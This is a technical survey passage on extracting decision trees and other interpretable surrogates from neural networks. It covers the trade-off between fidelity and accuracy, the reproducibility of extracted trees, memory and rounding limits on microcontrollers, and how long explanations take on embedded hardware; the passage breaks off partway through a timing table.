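Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, described a conflict between fidelity and accuracy. Since 1995, researchers had commonly judged rules extracted from neural networks by four criteria: fidelity, accuracy, consistency between training runs, and ease of reading. An algorithm by Zhou and colleagues could produce rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy, or the reverse, depending on its settings, and the four criteria gave no basis for choosing between them.

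Wherever the teacher is wrong, a surrogate can copy the mistake or give the right answer, but it can't do both. For a classifier with error rate e, this means that

fidelity + accuracy ≤ 2 − e

If the teacher is wrong on 10% of inputs and the surrogate agrees with it on 96%, the surrogate can be at most 94% accurate. At 100% fidelity, its accuracy must equal the teacher's 90%. Maximizing fidelity therefore conflicts with maximizing accuracy unless the teacher is perfect, and few real teachers are.

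Zhou argues that engineers should ignore fidelity if the surrogate will replace the teacher, and ignore accuracy if it will only explain the teacher. Bewley agrees and sees no coherent compromise between the two goals.

This rule makes sense for training a surrogate and for choosing among candidates, but the other number is still useful to an engineer. In the richest tenth of Eshbaugh's housing areas, the surrogate predicted prices better than the network. This suggests that the network extrapolates poorly to incomes above those in its training data, though it does not make the surrogate a better explanation.

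### Equal fidelity with different explanations

Even when fidelity is the right goal, very different surrogates may achieve it equally well. Suppose fast heartbeats and irregular heartbeats usually occur together in the test recordings. One tree splits first on heart rate and another on irregularity, and each matches the network on 95 of 100 recordings. A clinician who reads the first tree might look for a fever, while one who reads the second might look for atrial fibrillation. If the trees' mismatches fall on different recordings, their outputs differ from each other on ten of the 100.

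Zhou, Zhou and Hooker measured how often repeated extraction from the same model produces different trees. For each of eight data sets, they trained one random forest and extracted 100 six-layer trees from it. They trained each tree on a new random sample of artificial inputs, nine times the size of the original training data. They then repeated the experiment with an adaptive method, which generated inputs at each split until the choice of split was clear or the sample reached 500,000. They counted trees as different if any split used a different feature or threshold.

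| Data set | Different trees in 100 runs, fixed sample | Different trees in 100 runs, adaptive sample | Runs that produced the most common tree, adaptive sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression questionnaire | 100 | 6 | 86 |
| Breast cancer | 99 | 6 | 69 |
| Cars | 70 | 41 | 13 |
| Climate model failures | 100 | 4 | 86 |
| Abalone | 93 | 14 | 26 |
| Fetal heart monitoring | 100 | 9 | 68 |
| Red wine | 100 | 26 | 18 |
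| White wine | 100 | 25 | 30 |

On five data sets, 100 runs with the fixed sample produced 100 different trees, though some may have differed only by a slightly shifted threshold. Fidelity did not reveal the problem, since trees from both methods agreed with the forest on roughly 80% of inputs. In a separate simulation, raising the limit from 10,000 to a million inputs per split reduced the number of different trees to one, while agreement stayed around 95%.

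Ordinary trees trained only on the original data matched the forest's predictions about as often as the extracted trees did. A fidelity of 80% was therefore no evidence that extraction had captured anything specific to the forest. This result supports the recommendation in *Unifying VXAI* to compare surrogates with readable models trained directly on the data.

Zhou and colleagues distinguish between using the tree to replace the forest and using it to explain the forest. A tree that replaces the forest correctly describes how each decision comes about, even if chance shaped it. If the tree is supposed to explain the forest, another run should produce the same tree.

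The adaptive method needs so many inputs because the best two splits are often nearly equal. Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, give a general formula that also covers rule lists and algebraic formulas. They group candidate surrogates by structure, so two trees belong together if they use the same features at the same nodes. They then compare the average loss of the best candidate from each group, where the loss measures the mismatch with the teacher. For a fresh sample to favour the same winner, the number of inputs must satisfy

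n > 2Z²σ² / d²

In this formula, d is the difference in average loss between the winner and the runner-up, and σ is the standard deviation of that difference across inputs. Z is 1.645 if the engineer accepts a 5% risk that the winner changes. With σ = 0.3, a difference of 0.01 requires about 4,900 teacher queries, and a difference of 0.001 requires about 490,000. If two structures match the teacher equally well, d is zero and no number of queries will separate them. The procedure then stops at a preset limit and keeps whichever candidate is ahead.

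Lu and Lee (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, prove that each split in a distilled tree settles on one feature and threshold as the number of generated inputs grows. Their proof assumes that the algorithm picks the best split one node at a time, that inputs are sampled evenly from the whole range of each feature, and that a single best split exists. They argue that exact ties almost never occur in practice, and that either split would be reasonable if one did. Either would be reasonable for prediction, but a tie between heart rate and irregularity would leave a clinician with two possible reasons for the same result. Near-ties satisfy the assumptions, but resolving them can take more queries than an engineer can run.

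Small variations in the first split also change which inputs reach the splits below it, so instability grows with depth. Lu and Lee therefore repeat the search for a split about 100 times, with new inputs each time. They keep the feature chosen most often and then its most common threshold. This takes too long for a whole tree, so they do it only for the upper splits that people will read and grow the rest with an ordinary algorithm.

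In a test on an artificial function, eight of the nine readable splits used the same feature in every repetition, and the ninth did so in 97% of them. Agreement is easy in this test because the function has only two features. The depression questionnaire in the table has 88 features, and producing the same tree in 86 of 100 runs took up to half a million inputs per split.

Even when a tree's splits are stable, they depend on which teacher the tree imitates. Lu and Lee distilled two black-box models of Boston house prices, a random forest and a support vector machine, into trees. Both black-box models predicted prices much better than linear regression did. The forest's tree relied most on the share of lower-status residents, the number of rooms and air pollution. The support vector machine's tree also used residents' status and the number of rooms, but used crime instead of pollution.

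The readable splits accounted for 74.5% of the improvement in fit in the forest's tree but only 26.3% in the other tree, so someone who read only the stable part of the other tree would miss most of what it does. Two of that tree's branches contained no real observations, because sampling evenly over the whole range had created combinations absent from the data.

Lu and Lee regard both explanations as valid and suggest that a property consultant could choose the forest's tree for a client who cares about the environment and the other tree for one who worries about safety. Both trees may correctly describe their own teachers, but a client's interests don't determine what drives house prices in Boston. Even networks of the same design can differ this way. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that models with similar performance can have noticeably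 different attributions, especially if their training started from different random weights.

A more direct test is to compare the features that the surrogate and the teacher use. *Unifying VXAI* found only three publications that do this. One approach computes attributions for both models on the same input and counts how many of their top features match. If the teacher's top three are irregularity, spike width and heart rate, and the surrogate's are irregularity, heart rate and age, two of the three match. But different attribution methods can disagree about the same model and input, so a low score may result from the method rather than from a difference between the models.

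Engineers can also choose test inputs on which two equally faithful surrogates disagree. For the two heart-rhythm trees, these would be recordings of fast but regular beats and slow but irregular ones. If the network labels the regular beats normal and the irregular ones abnormal, the tree that tests for irregularity is the better explanation, even though both trees scored 95% on the original recordings.

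## How much fidelity fits in a small memory

A hallway lamp with a switch at every door is on when an odd number of switches are up. This rule, called parity, is about the worst case for a decision tree. Flipping any one switch changes the lamp, so no one can tell whether it is on without checking every switch. A tree that is always right must therefore test all n switches on every path, which takes 2ⁿ leaves, or 65,536 for 16 switches.

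A smaller tree, even one with 15 levels and 32,768 leaves, matches the lamp no more often than a coin toss does when all settings are equally likely. *A Strong Direct Sum Theorem for Distributional Query Complexity* (2024) gives a short proof. A path with fewer than n tests leaves some switch untested. Flipping that switch changes the lamp's state but not the path, so the leaf's answer is right exactly half the time.

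A neural network needs only 16 hidden units for the same job. If k is the number of switches that are up, the units can compute max(0, k), max(0, k − 1) and so on up to max(0, k − 15), and the output is

k − 2·max(0, k − 1) + 2·max(0, k − 2) − …

which is 1 when k is odd and 0 when it is even. This network has 289 parameters and takes up about 1.2 kB at 32 bits each. The tree's 65,535 tests would take up about 262 kB at four bytes each.

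Real teachers are unlikely to be this difficult. In *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* (2019), training a network on parity failed completely when all inputs were equally likely, but succeeded when the inputs were biased. Biased inputs also help a tree, because single switches carry some information about the lamp. *The Role of Depth, Width, and Tree Size in Expressiveness* (2024) points out that on uniform inputs the early splits don't separate the classes at all, so a tree algorithm has nothing to guide its choice of splits.

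The limit also depends on the surrogate's form. Vidal and Ferry describe decision diagrams, which are like trees except that branches can merge. A diagram for the lamp only has to track whether the count so far is odd or even, so 31 tests are enough for 16 switches.

### When a network contains a short tree

Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, asks when an algorithm can find a simple student efficiently. The paper's central definition, PAC-distillation, adapts a standard definition of learning (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). An algorithm distills one class of models into another if, for any teacher f in the first class and any distribution of inputs, it returns a student g in the second class that satisfies

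P[g(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε

with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the student has a fidelity of at least 95% in at least 99 runs out of 100. A learning algorithm would see only the labels of some examples, whereas a distillation algorithm also gets the teacher itself, including its weights.

The network's weights matter because finding a small tree is NP-hard for an algorithm that can only run the network and look at its outputs. Boix-Adserà avoids this by assuming the linear representation hypothesis. Suppose the network behaves exactly like a tree in which one path begins with "over 60" and "high cholesterol". Under the hypothesis, some fixed weighted sum of the network's internal activations equals 1 for patients who meet both conditions and 0 for everyone else. Such a sum must exist for every path that starts at the root, including unfinished ones. The weights in each sum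 must also be small, forming a vector of length at most τ.

The algorithm starts with single conditions and fits a linear model to the activations to check which ones the network represents in this way. It adds one more condition to each that passes, checks again, and repeats this up to the depth of the tree. The search stays manageable because only a limited number of combinations can have small weights. A second stage assembles the surviving combinations into the tree that best matches the network.

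Under the hypothesis, the running time is polynomial in the number of features, the number of neurons, the size of the tree, τ and 1/ε. For arbitrary inputs it also grows with 2^r, where r is the tree's depth. This factor disappears for uniform inputs because few of them reach the deep nodes. A node at depth k receives one input in 2^k, so cutting off a 1,000-node tree at 17 levels changes less than 1% of its answers.

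Boix-Adserà tested the algorithm on networks trained to imitate random trees with 100 yes-or-no features. For trees five levels deep, the match improved as the search kept more candidate combinations at each step. With 10, the extracted trees were right on 69% to 81% of inputs. With 100, they were right on 87% to 97%, and with 1,000, four of the five were perfect and the fifth reached 97%. The largest search checked about 540,000 of the roughly 2.5 billion possible combinations. Because these networks had learned from trees, there was a short tree for the search to find. The experiments don't show how often a network trained on medical records contains one.

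The paper also shows that ln(1/δ)/ε inputs are enough, however complicated the teacher and student classes are, if the student class contains an arbitrarily close match for every teacher. For 99% fidelity with 95% confidence, that is 300 inputs, although finding the student may still take a very long time. A fixed memory limit usually breaks the matching condition, since the largest tree that fits on a chip won't match every teacher. In the worst case, the number of inputs needed to find the best student that fits then grows in proportion to the number of possible inputs.

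Some networks can be described briefly, but not by a small tree. *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) studies networks that repeat one local rule many times across a graph. Writing out the repetitions as an ordinary tree adds the rule's depth each round, so ten rounds of a three-level rule make a path of 30 tests. The paper extends Boix-Adserà's algorithm to recover the repeated rule instead.

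### Surrogates that match on every input

A surrogate can also match its teacher exactly. For a random forest, an engineer can take the first tree, attach a copy of the second to each of its leaves, attach the third to each of the new leaves, and so on. Each final leaf holds the majority vote. Komusiewicz, Kunz and colleagues (2023), in *On Computing Optimal Tree Ensembles*, show that ℓ trees with s tests each fit into a single tree with at most

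(s + 1)^ℓ − 1

tests. For ten trees with seven tests each, that is about 1.07 billion. Exponential growth is sometimes unavoidable. By their lower bound, there are data sets that nine trees with seven tests each classify correctly but no single tree with fewer than about 58,000 tests can.

Typical forests are much easier, because their trees overlap. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, divide the input space into cells along every threshold in the forest. The forest gives the same answer throughout each cell, so their algorithm can find the smallest exact tree for small blocks of cells and combine the results into larger blocks. They applied it to forests of ten trees, each at most three levels deep. The table gives the average number of leaves.

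| Data set | Whole forest | Exact tree, least depth | Exact tree, fewest leaves | Least-depth tree after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61.1 | 2,279.4 | 890.1 | 35.9 |
| Diabetes | 53.7 | 460.1 | 169.7 | 79.0 |
| Seeds | 55.7 | 450.9 | 214.6 | 21.5 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 46.7 | 119.9 | 37.1 | 31.2 |
| Credit (FICO) | 47.3 | 71.3 | 39.2 | 15.8 |
| Pulsars (HTRU2) | 42.6 | 20.2 | 11.9 | 13.2 |

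Converting each forest into a single exact tree shrank the pulsar model but made the breast-cancer model many times larger. Much of the growth comes from having to match the forest even on inputs that don't exist, such as pregnant men. Pruning removes any split that sends all the training cases the same way. The pruned tree still matches the forest on every training case, but it is no longer guaranteed to match on other inputs. Average accuracy fell only from 80.4% to 80.3%. On breast cancer it fell from 95.3% to 94.6%, so the pruned tree and the forest must have disagreed on at least 0.7% of new cases.

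Another option is to keep the forest and remove redundant trees. Vidal and Ferry describe a 2025 method that reweights the trees, removes those it no longer needs, and searches for any input on which the smaller forest gives a different answer from the original. If it finds one, it adds that input as a constraint and repeats the process. Two 2026 versions require agreement only on plausible inputs, which lets them remove more trees. The smaller forest saves memory, but a reader still has to interpret multiple trees.

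Many neural networks can also be represented exactly as trees. In a ReLU network, each hidden unit either passes on its input or outputs zero, and once the set of units that are on is fixed, the rest of the calculation is linear. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that a tree can reproduce any feedforward network of this kind by testing which units are on. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) works through a tiny controller whose tree has three leaves. But *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) notes that the size of a directly translated tree grows exponentially with the network. Conversely, *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) shows that M neurons can represent a tree with 2^M leaves.

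Some on-off patterns of a network's units can never occur. With only two input features, for example, a layer of sixteen units can produce at most 137 of its 65,536 patterns. But even a small exact tree is hard to read, because each test uses a weighted sum of all the features. For the heart patch's 512 signal values, each test in the first layer would need 513 stored numbers.

### Counting the bytes

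An ordinary test in a decision tree stores only a feature and a threshold. If each takes one byte, a balanced tree with 15 tests and 16 yes-or-no leaves fits in 32 bytes. With 32-bit thresholds, the same tree takes 77 bytes.

This count includes no addresses because the chip can calculate the position of the next test. In a balanced tree, the two tests below test i can be stored at positions 2i and 2i + 1. *Boosted Trees on a Diet* (2025) stores ensembles of trees without addresses. It also lets tests share stored thresholds, and a threshold for a yes-or-no feature can take as little as one bit.

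Leaving a slot for every possible position wastes space in lopsided trees. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) reports trees 20 levels deep with about 4,200 tests each. A full 20-level layout would need more than a million slots, or about 2 MB at two bytes each. Storing only the actual tests, each with two 2-byte addresses, takes about 25 kB.

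The next table compares several surrogates. The large tree stores addresses, each curve has 256 points, and each surface for a pair of features is a 32-by-32 grid.

| Surrogate | At 32 bits | At 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Tree with 15 tests | 77 bytes | 32 bytes |
| Exact breast-cancer tree with 2,279 leaves | 21 kB | 14 kB |
| Additive model, 12 curves | 12 kB | 3 kB |
| The same model with all 66 pairs of features | 283 kB | 71 kB |
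| Second network the size of the heart patch's | 64 kB | 16 kB |
| Soft tree, eight levels, 784 pixels | 811 kB | 203 kB |

An ordinary decision tree becomes too large for a person to follow long before it fills a microcontroller's memory. For soft trees, surfaces and second networks, memory is the tighter limit. A soft tree with the dimensions of Frosst and Hinton's has about 203,000 parameters, including the leaves. At 32 bits each, they would take up most of a 1 MB Flash memory, not counting the teacher.

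These figures are for storage, usually flash. *InTreeger* (2025) turns trees into nested if-else statements, which suits chips with little working memory because the tree becomes part of the program. It also uses only integers, since many of the lowest-power chips have no floating-point hardware.

### What rounding changes

Storing a threshold in fewer bits moves it. Suppose a tree tests whether the time between heartbeats exceeds 843 milliseconds, and patients' values are spread evenly from 600 to 1,100. An 8-bit format with steps of 8 milliseconds would store the threshold as 840, which sends 0.6% of patients down the wrong branch. A 4-bit format with steps of 128 milliseconds would store it as 896 and misdirect 10.6%. A misdirected patient still gets the same answer if both branches lead to it, but each further test on the path can misdirect more patients.

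If a sensor reports heart rate in whole numbers, rounding a threshold down changes nothing, because "over 100.6" means the same as "over 100". Rounding to the nearest whole number gives "over 101", which sends a patient at exactly 101 down the wrong branch.

*TreeLUT* (2025) warns that rounding thresholds after training can introduce significant errors, and recommends rounding the features before training instead. The training algorithm then picks the best thresholds among those the chip can store. An engineer could do the same for a surrogate by giving the original inputs to the teacher and the rounded inputs to the tree. The measured fidelity would then account for the loss from rounding.

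In boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees, the values in the leaves also need rounding. *FQTree* (2026) rounds each tree's values before training the next one, so later trees can correct the rounding errors of earlier ones. Trees whose values cover a narrow range get fewer bits.

### Fidelity at different sizes

Rounding affects neural networks more gradually. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) examines the effect on a language model with 0.6 billion parameters by comparing its answers to multiple-choice questions with those of its 8-bit copy. Groups of weights share scaling information, which adds a quarter of a bit to each weight in groups of 128 and a whole bit in groups of 32. Smaller groups are more precise but take more memory.

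| Format | Bits per weight, with scaling | Same answer as the 8-bit copy |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 16 | 95.0% |
| 6-bit, groups of 128 | 6.25 | 84.2% |
| 4-bit, groups of 32 | 5 | 56.0% |
| 4-bit, groups of 128 | 4.25 | 49.4% |

The first part of this decline does not show up in accuracy. The 6-bit copy answered 49.8% of questions correctly and the 8-bit copy 49.5%, yet they gave different answers to nearly one question in six. At 4.25 bits, accuracy fell to 36.8%. An engineer who checked only accuracy might not notice that a surrogate distilled from the 8-bit copy matched the 6-bit copy less closely.

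The model is tens of thousands of times larger than the heart patch's network, so the percentages won't apply to the patch. They also vary between large models. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), one 8-bit format changed 21 of a model's 2,400 decisions and another changed 51, while restarting the unrounded model changed none.

A tree-based model that uses more memory can have lower fidelity. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) distilled a neural network that reconfigures a power grid into a tree with 199 nodes and a forest with 190,628 nodes. At four bytes per node, the tree takes about 0.8 kB and the forest about 760 kB. The tree chose the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test situations, and the forest did so in only 63.3%. This is probably because the training labels were random draws from the network's probabilities,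 three for each situation, and the forest blended them while the small tree picked out the most common action. Training both on the network's top choice would be a fairer test of size.

The placement of a tree's tests also matters. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) compared trees with 3, 7, 15 and 31 tests. With enough tests, trees that grew deeper only in some branches came closer to the teacher's results than full trees of the same size. However, the study measured the reward each controller earned, and a tree can earn a reward similar to the teacher's while taking different actions.

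### Choosing an explanation for a microcontroller

In *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices*, Dehghani, Thakker and colleagues (2026) worked out a memory budget for a whole device, assuming a Cortex-M7 microcontroller with 512 kB of SRAM and 2 MB (2,048 kB) of Flash, running a network that classifies photographs of skin lesions. They set aside 64 kB of SRAM for the system, 64 kB for the program's temporary data and 200 kB for the network, which left 184 kB for explanations. The network also took up 1,500 kB of Flash, leaving 548 kB. The 8-bit soft tree in the earlier table would fit in that remaining Flash, but the 32-bit version would not.

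The study compares heatmaps instead of surrogates. Most are versions of class activation mapping (CAM), which takes the 7-by-7 grid of features near the end of the network and scores each cell by how much it supports the predicted class. Some versions shrink the grid, while others keep only the highest-scoring cells or reduce every score to on or off. Counting different settings separately, the study compares 67 versions.

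A language model shortlisted up to five methods for each of three sets of priorities: clinical use, low resource use and a balance between them. Fixed rules then removed any method that exceeded the memory limits, ran the network too many times or needed a larger computer. They removed Grad-CAM, a popular method that uses the network's gradients, because it needed a larger computer.

To measure fidelity, Dehghani and colleagues divided each image into 196 patches and ranked them by heatmap score. They blurred the patches in 20 steps, starting with the highest-ranked, and recorded the network's score for its original answer. They also did the reverse, starting from a blurred image and restoring the patches in the same order. If the heatmap marks what the network relies on, the score should fall quickly in the first test and rise quickly in the second. The combined measure is

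F = (insertion area + average drop + 1 − deletion area) ÷ 3

The two areas lie under the curves of the network's score, and the average drop is how far the score falls during blurring. Each quantity is rescaled so that the worst of the 67 versions gets 0 and the best gets 1, except the deletion area, for which the worst gets 1 and the best gets 0 before the subtraction. A value of 0.94 therefore depends on which versions are compared and doesn't mean 94% agreement, and adding a much worse heatmap could raise the scores of the others. The measure also counts the blurring test twice, because the deletion area and the average drop add up to between 2.304 and 2.306 for every version listed in the published results, so either can be calculated almost exactly from the other.

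Dehghani and colleagues also measured stability, meaning how similar the heatmap stays when the image is slightly shifted and noisy. Shrinking the grid improved stability and ruined fidelity:

| Grid | Fidelity score | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 0.940 | 0.820 |
| 6 by 6 | 0.767 | 0.866 |
| 4 by 4 | 0.604 | 0.878 |
| 1 by 1 | 0.050 | 1.000 |

A heatmap with a single cell is perfectly stable because it looks the same for every image, and it tells a dermatologist nothing.

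The last step was to compare the versions on fidelity, stability and resource use together. A version stayed on the Pareto front if no other version was at least as good on all three and better on at least one. The front contained 16 of 55 versions in the low-resource case, 12 of 45 in the clinical case and 13 of 45 in the balanced case. All three fronts included a version with a fidelity of 0.050 because its stability was perfect. Plain CAM had the lowest resource use and tied for the highest fidelity, and the final selection included it in every case. In the balanced and low-resource cases, the selection also included an on-off version with a fidelity of 0.731 and slightly better stability.

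The time and memory figures are the weakest part of the study. Dehghani and colleagues did not run anything on a physical microcontroller. They timed the heatmaps in their own computing environment, took memory use from estimates, and combined the two with weights of 85% and 15%. Different settings of one method could share the same memory estimate, so the front could not properly reflect the memory saved by a smaller grid.

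## Explanation speed on embedded hardware

A local surrogate is slow to build on a small chip because it needs many outputs from the teacher. *Vegetation Health Classification for Low-Data and Edge Hardware Deployment* (Cheng and Li, 2026) describes an image classifier that compares the colours in a drone photograph with the average colours of dry, mixed and dense vegetation. On an ESP32, a cheap microcontroller with 520 kB of internal RAM, each inference took 23 milliseconds. At that speed, the queries alone would take 23 seconds for a local surrogate fitted to 1,000 variations of one photograph, and almost two minutes for one fitted to 5,000.

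Even that estimate assumes the chip generates the variations itself. In the test, a computer sent each photograph to the chip over a serial cable, and the whole process took 326 milliseconds per photograph. If the computer sent all 1,000 variations the same way, the explanation would take nearly five and a half minutes.

A tree of depth d needs at most d comparisons for any input, so an engineer can check before deployment that every answer will arrive in time. Even at 100 clock cycles each, ten comparisons would take 10 microseconds at 100 megahertz, plus the time to compute the features the tree tests. Sampling methods are less predictable. In 50 trials on a T4, a graphics processor for servers, *AdaptiveDeltaXAI* (2026) measured an average of 283 milliseconds for a LIME explanation, but about one run in twenty took longer than 558 milliseconds. Methods that keep sampling until the answer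 is stable, such as S-LIME, can vary far more.

### Metis and the networking controllers

When a tree replaces the teacher, the device gets both the decision and the explanation at the tree's speed. *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) presents Metis, a tool that replaces neural networks that manage internet traffic with trees. One of these networks, AuTO, schedules data transfers in a data centre by giving each one a priority, a speed limit and a route. It took 62 milliseconds per decision on average, and short transfers finished before then, so AuTO could schedule only long transfers individually. Another network, Pensieve, runs in a viewer's web browser and chooses one of six bit rates for the next four seconds of a video.

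Metis extracts a tree much as VIPER does, except that the network takes over when the tree reaches an unfamiliar situation. Metis then prunes the tree to 200 leaves for Pensieve and 2,000 for each of AuTO's two networks. The conversion took less than 40 seconds.

Using the tree cut AuTO's measured decision time by a factor of 26.8, to about 2.3 milliseconds. A balanced tree with 2,000 leaves is only 11 levels deep, so the surrounding software probably took up most of the remaining time. Meng and colleagues also ran the tree on a SmartNIC, a network card with its own processor. Such cards can hardly run a neural network, which needs floating-point arithmetic, but a tree is just a series of branching instructions. Decisions on the card took a measured average of 9.37 microseconds, though the researchers call the experiment preliminary.

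The faster tree could schedule 33% more transfers individually in one of two sets of traffic. Average completion times fell by 1.5% in one set and 4.4% in the other, even though the tree had not been trained on medium-sized transfers. For Pensieve, the tree mainly reduced loading time. The network added 1,370 kB to the web page, which delayed the video by 9.4 seconds on a typical connection in the tests, while the tree delayed it by 0.06 seconds.

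The trees performed almost as well as the networks. Pensieve's score for viewing quality fell by less than 0.6%, and AuTO's performance by no more than 2%. Their fidelity was lower. The Pensieve tree chose the same bit rate as the network in 84.3% of cases, and the tree for AuTO's long transfers made the same choice in 93.6%. According to Meng and colleagues, the mismatches had little effect on performance because the tree's choices were close to the network's. The Pensieve tree is therefore good enough to replace the network, but someone using it to explain the network would get an explanation for a bit rate the network did not choose about one time in six.

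The tree reproduced one of the network's faults. On a steady connection of 3,000 kilobits per second, the best bit rate is always 2,850. Pensieve chose it only 0.4% of the time and otherwise switched between 1,850 and 4,300, and so did the tree. After the researchers added more examples of the neglected bit rates to the tree's training data, the new tree scored about 1% higher than the network on average. An engineer could make the same correction to any tree that replaces its teacher network, but the corrected tree would no longer explain why the original network switches back and forth.

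These tests of Metis covered only networks with fewer than ten layers, and Meng and colleagues point out that a tree can't faithfully copy a recurrent network, which keeps a hidden memory of earlier inputs.

### Readable models trained without a teacher

An engineer can also train a readable model directly on the true answers. Meng and colleagues expected this to work badly for their controllers, but it is common in classification. However, readable models are not always fast. Jaiswal, Andersen and colleagues (2026), in *On-Device Interpretable Tsetlin Machine-Based Intrusion Detection for Secure IoMT*, compared several models that detect attacks on networks of medical devices. Their main model, a Tsetlin machine, learns rules made of yes-or-no conditions joined by AND. A rule might require short packets, a certain range of ports and no reply. When all of a rule's conditions are met, it votes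 for or against one class, and the model picks the class with the most votes.

The speed tests ran on a MacBook with an M4 chip and on a Raspberry Pi 5, a credit-card-sized computer with a 2.4 GHz processor and up to 8 GB of memory. The sparse version of the Tsetlin machine uses fewer and shorter rules.

| Model | F1 | MacBook, µs per input | Raspberry Pi 5, µs per input | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
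| Tsetlin machine | 97.8% | 66.2 | 230.4 | 11.1 MB |
| Sparse Tsetlin machine | 97.3% | 16.9 | 222.8 | 6.0 MB |
| Decision tree | 94.5% | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.9 MB |
| Random forest | 95.1% | 3.7 | 17.8 | 127 MB |
| Neural network | 87.3% | 6.8 | 58.4 | 0.1 MB |

On the Raspberry Pi, the Tsetlin machine took almost four times as long as the neural network and nearly 900 times as long as the decision tree. It could still process more than 4,000 inputs a second. The difference in F1 may be partly due to training, because the researchers balanced the Tsetlin machine's data with artificial examples but used class weights for the other models.

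Laptop timings were a poor guide to speed on the Raspberry Pi. The sparse Tsetlin machine was four times as fast as the full one on the MacBook, but only 3% faster on the Pi. Neither version would fit on a typical microcontroller, which has less than a megabyte of Flash. The full version also used 162 MB of working memory.

Fidelity doesn't apply to these models because they have no teacher. The votes produce the decision, so they explain it exactly, including when it is wrong. In one example, the machine labelled an attacker's early scouting as a break-in by 32 votes to 7. An analyst could look up the rules behind those 32 votes, but the machine has 2,000 rules, and Jaiswal and colleagues did not test whether people could follow them.

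### TreeSHAP on the same task with different models

If the teacher stays in use, the device has to produce the explanation as well as the decision. For tree ensembles, TreeSHAP avoids the thousands of queries that Kernel SHAP makes. It follows the paths in every tree, works out which combinations of features would lead to each leaf, and calculates Shapley values from them. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of leaves and roughly with the square of the depth.

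In *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, Tolay (2026) timed TreeSHAP on three models that detect attacks on internet-connected devices. The models had nearly the same F1 on a test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless records, but TreeSHAP took much longer to explain some than others.

| Model | F1 | One prediction | One explanation | 5,000 explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.981 | 0.05 ms | 1.3 ms | 5.6 s |
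| Random forest | 0.983 | 14.1 ms | 126 ms | 701 s |
| XGBoost | 0.984 | 0.27 ms | 3.3 ms | 1.5 s |

Tolay measured all these figures on a Windows computer with a ten-core Intel processor and 32 GB of memory, and ran each batch of 5,000 explanations only once. He warns against applying the figures to small devices. The forest had 150 trees of up to 20 levels and took up 22 MB, while XGBoost had 300 trees of up to eight levels and took up 0.9 MB. The forest's greater depth and size probably account for much of its extra time.

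The forest took 476 times as long as XGBoost for the batch but only 38 times as long for a single record. The single-record figures are the relevant ones for a device that explains alarms one at a time. Batch timing can also make predictions look faster than they would be in use. Tolay's decision tree took 49 microseconds to classify a single record but less than 0.1 microseconds per record in the batch. The 0.26 microseconds that Jaiswal and colleagues reported for their tree is probably also a batch average.

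Tolay checked on 50 records that XGBoost's attributions added up to the model's output, and the error never exceeded a few millionths. This confirms that the calculation was correct but doesn't show that the attributions are easy to interpret. He also changed each input slightly, without changing the predicted class, and compared the five most important features before and after. The average overlap, measured with the score Zhou and colleagues used for S-LIME, was 0.89 for the forest, 0.87 for the decision tree and 0.78 for XGBoost. XGBoost therefore had the least stable explanations, although it had the fastest batch explanations.

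TreeSHAP is hardly necessary for a single tree, since the path through the tree already explains the decision. On this task, the decision tree's F1 was only 0.3 percentage points lower than XGBoost's. An engineer could deploy the tree and get exact explanations with almost no extra computation, though a path may contain up to 20 conditions.

### Explanations from gradients

For neural networks, the fastest explanations in these studies use quantities that the network can compute in a few passes. One is the gradient, which measures how much the output would change after a tiny change in each input. A single backward pass computes the gradient for every input, whereas LIME needs many separate queries. Like the I-Net, these methods need access to the network's weights.

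Taguta, Nturambirwe and Nyirenda (2026), in *Real-World Deployment and Performance Characterisation of Fog-Based Deep Learning*, used a gradient-based version of SHAP in a South African cold room for apples. A neural network on a Raspberry Pi 4 with 4 GB of memory predicted the temperature about five minutes ahead. If the prediction fell outside −0.5 °C to 1 °C, the Pi also calculated attributions, using 100 earlier records for comparison.

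During weeks of live operation, inference took 228 milliseconds, and the explanation added about 195. The whole process, including messages between programs, took about 555 milliseconds without an explanation and 750 with one. Both were easily fast enough, since new readings arrived every five minutes. Average processor use was 1.89% in cycles without an explanation and 2.42% in cycles with one. But the computer and its radio gateway together drew about 8 watts, thousands of times the power budget of many microcontrollers.

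Humidity and the previous temperature appeared most often among the three main features in the explanations. Taguta and colleagues tested the accuracy of the temperature predictions but not the fidelity of the attributions, so the quality of the explanation produced in those 195 milliseconds is unknown.

Basaran and Dressler (2025), in *XAI-on-RAN*, measured both speed and fidelity. Their network predicts the download speed of a mobile phone from recent radio measurements. Some of its explanations come from integrated gradients, a method that moves in small steps from a neutral input b to the actual input x. The attribution of feature i is

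(x_i − b_i) × average gradient for feature i along the way

Suppose the teacher computes x², the neutral input is 0 and the actual input is 3. Between these inputs, the gradient rises evenly from 0 to 6 and averages 3, so the attribution is 3 × 3 = 9, which equals the change in the output. Using only the gradient at the end point would give 6 × 3 = 18.

The study compared this method with SHAP and with attention, the weights that the network itself places on earlier time steps. The tests ran on a server with an NVIDIA A100, a powerful data-centre graphics processor. The total times include a small communication delay.

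| Explanation | Time added | Total time | How they got the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 5.3 ms | measured |
| Attention | 0.6 ms | 5.9 ms | measured |
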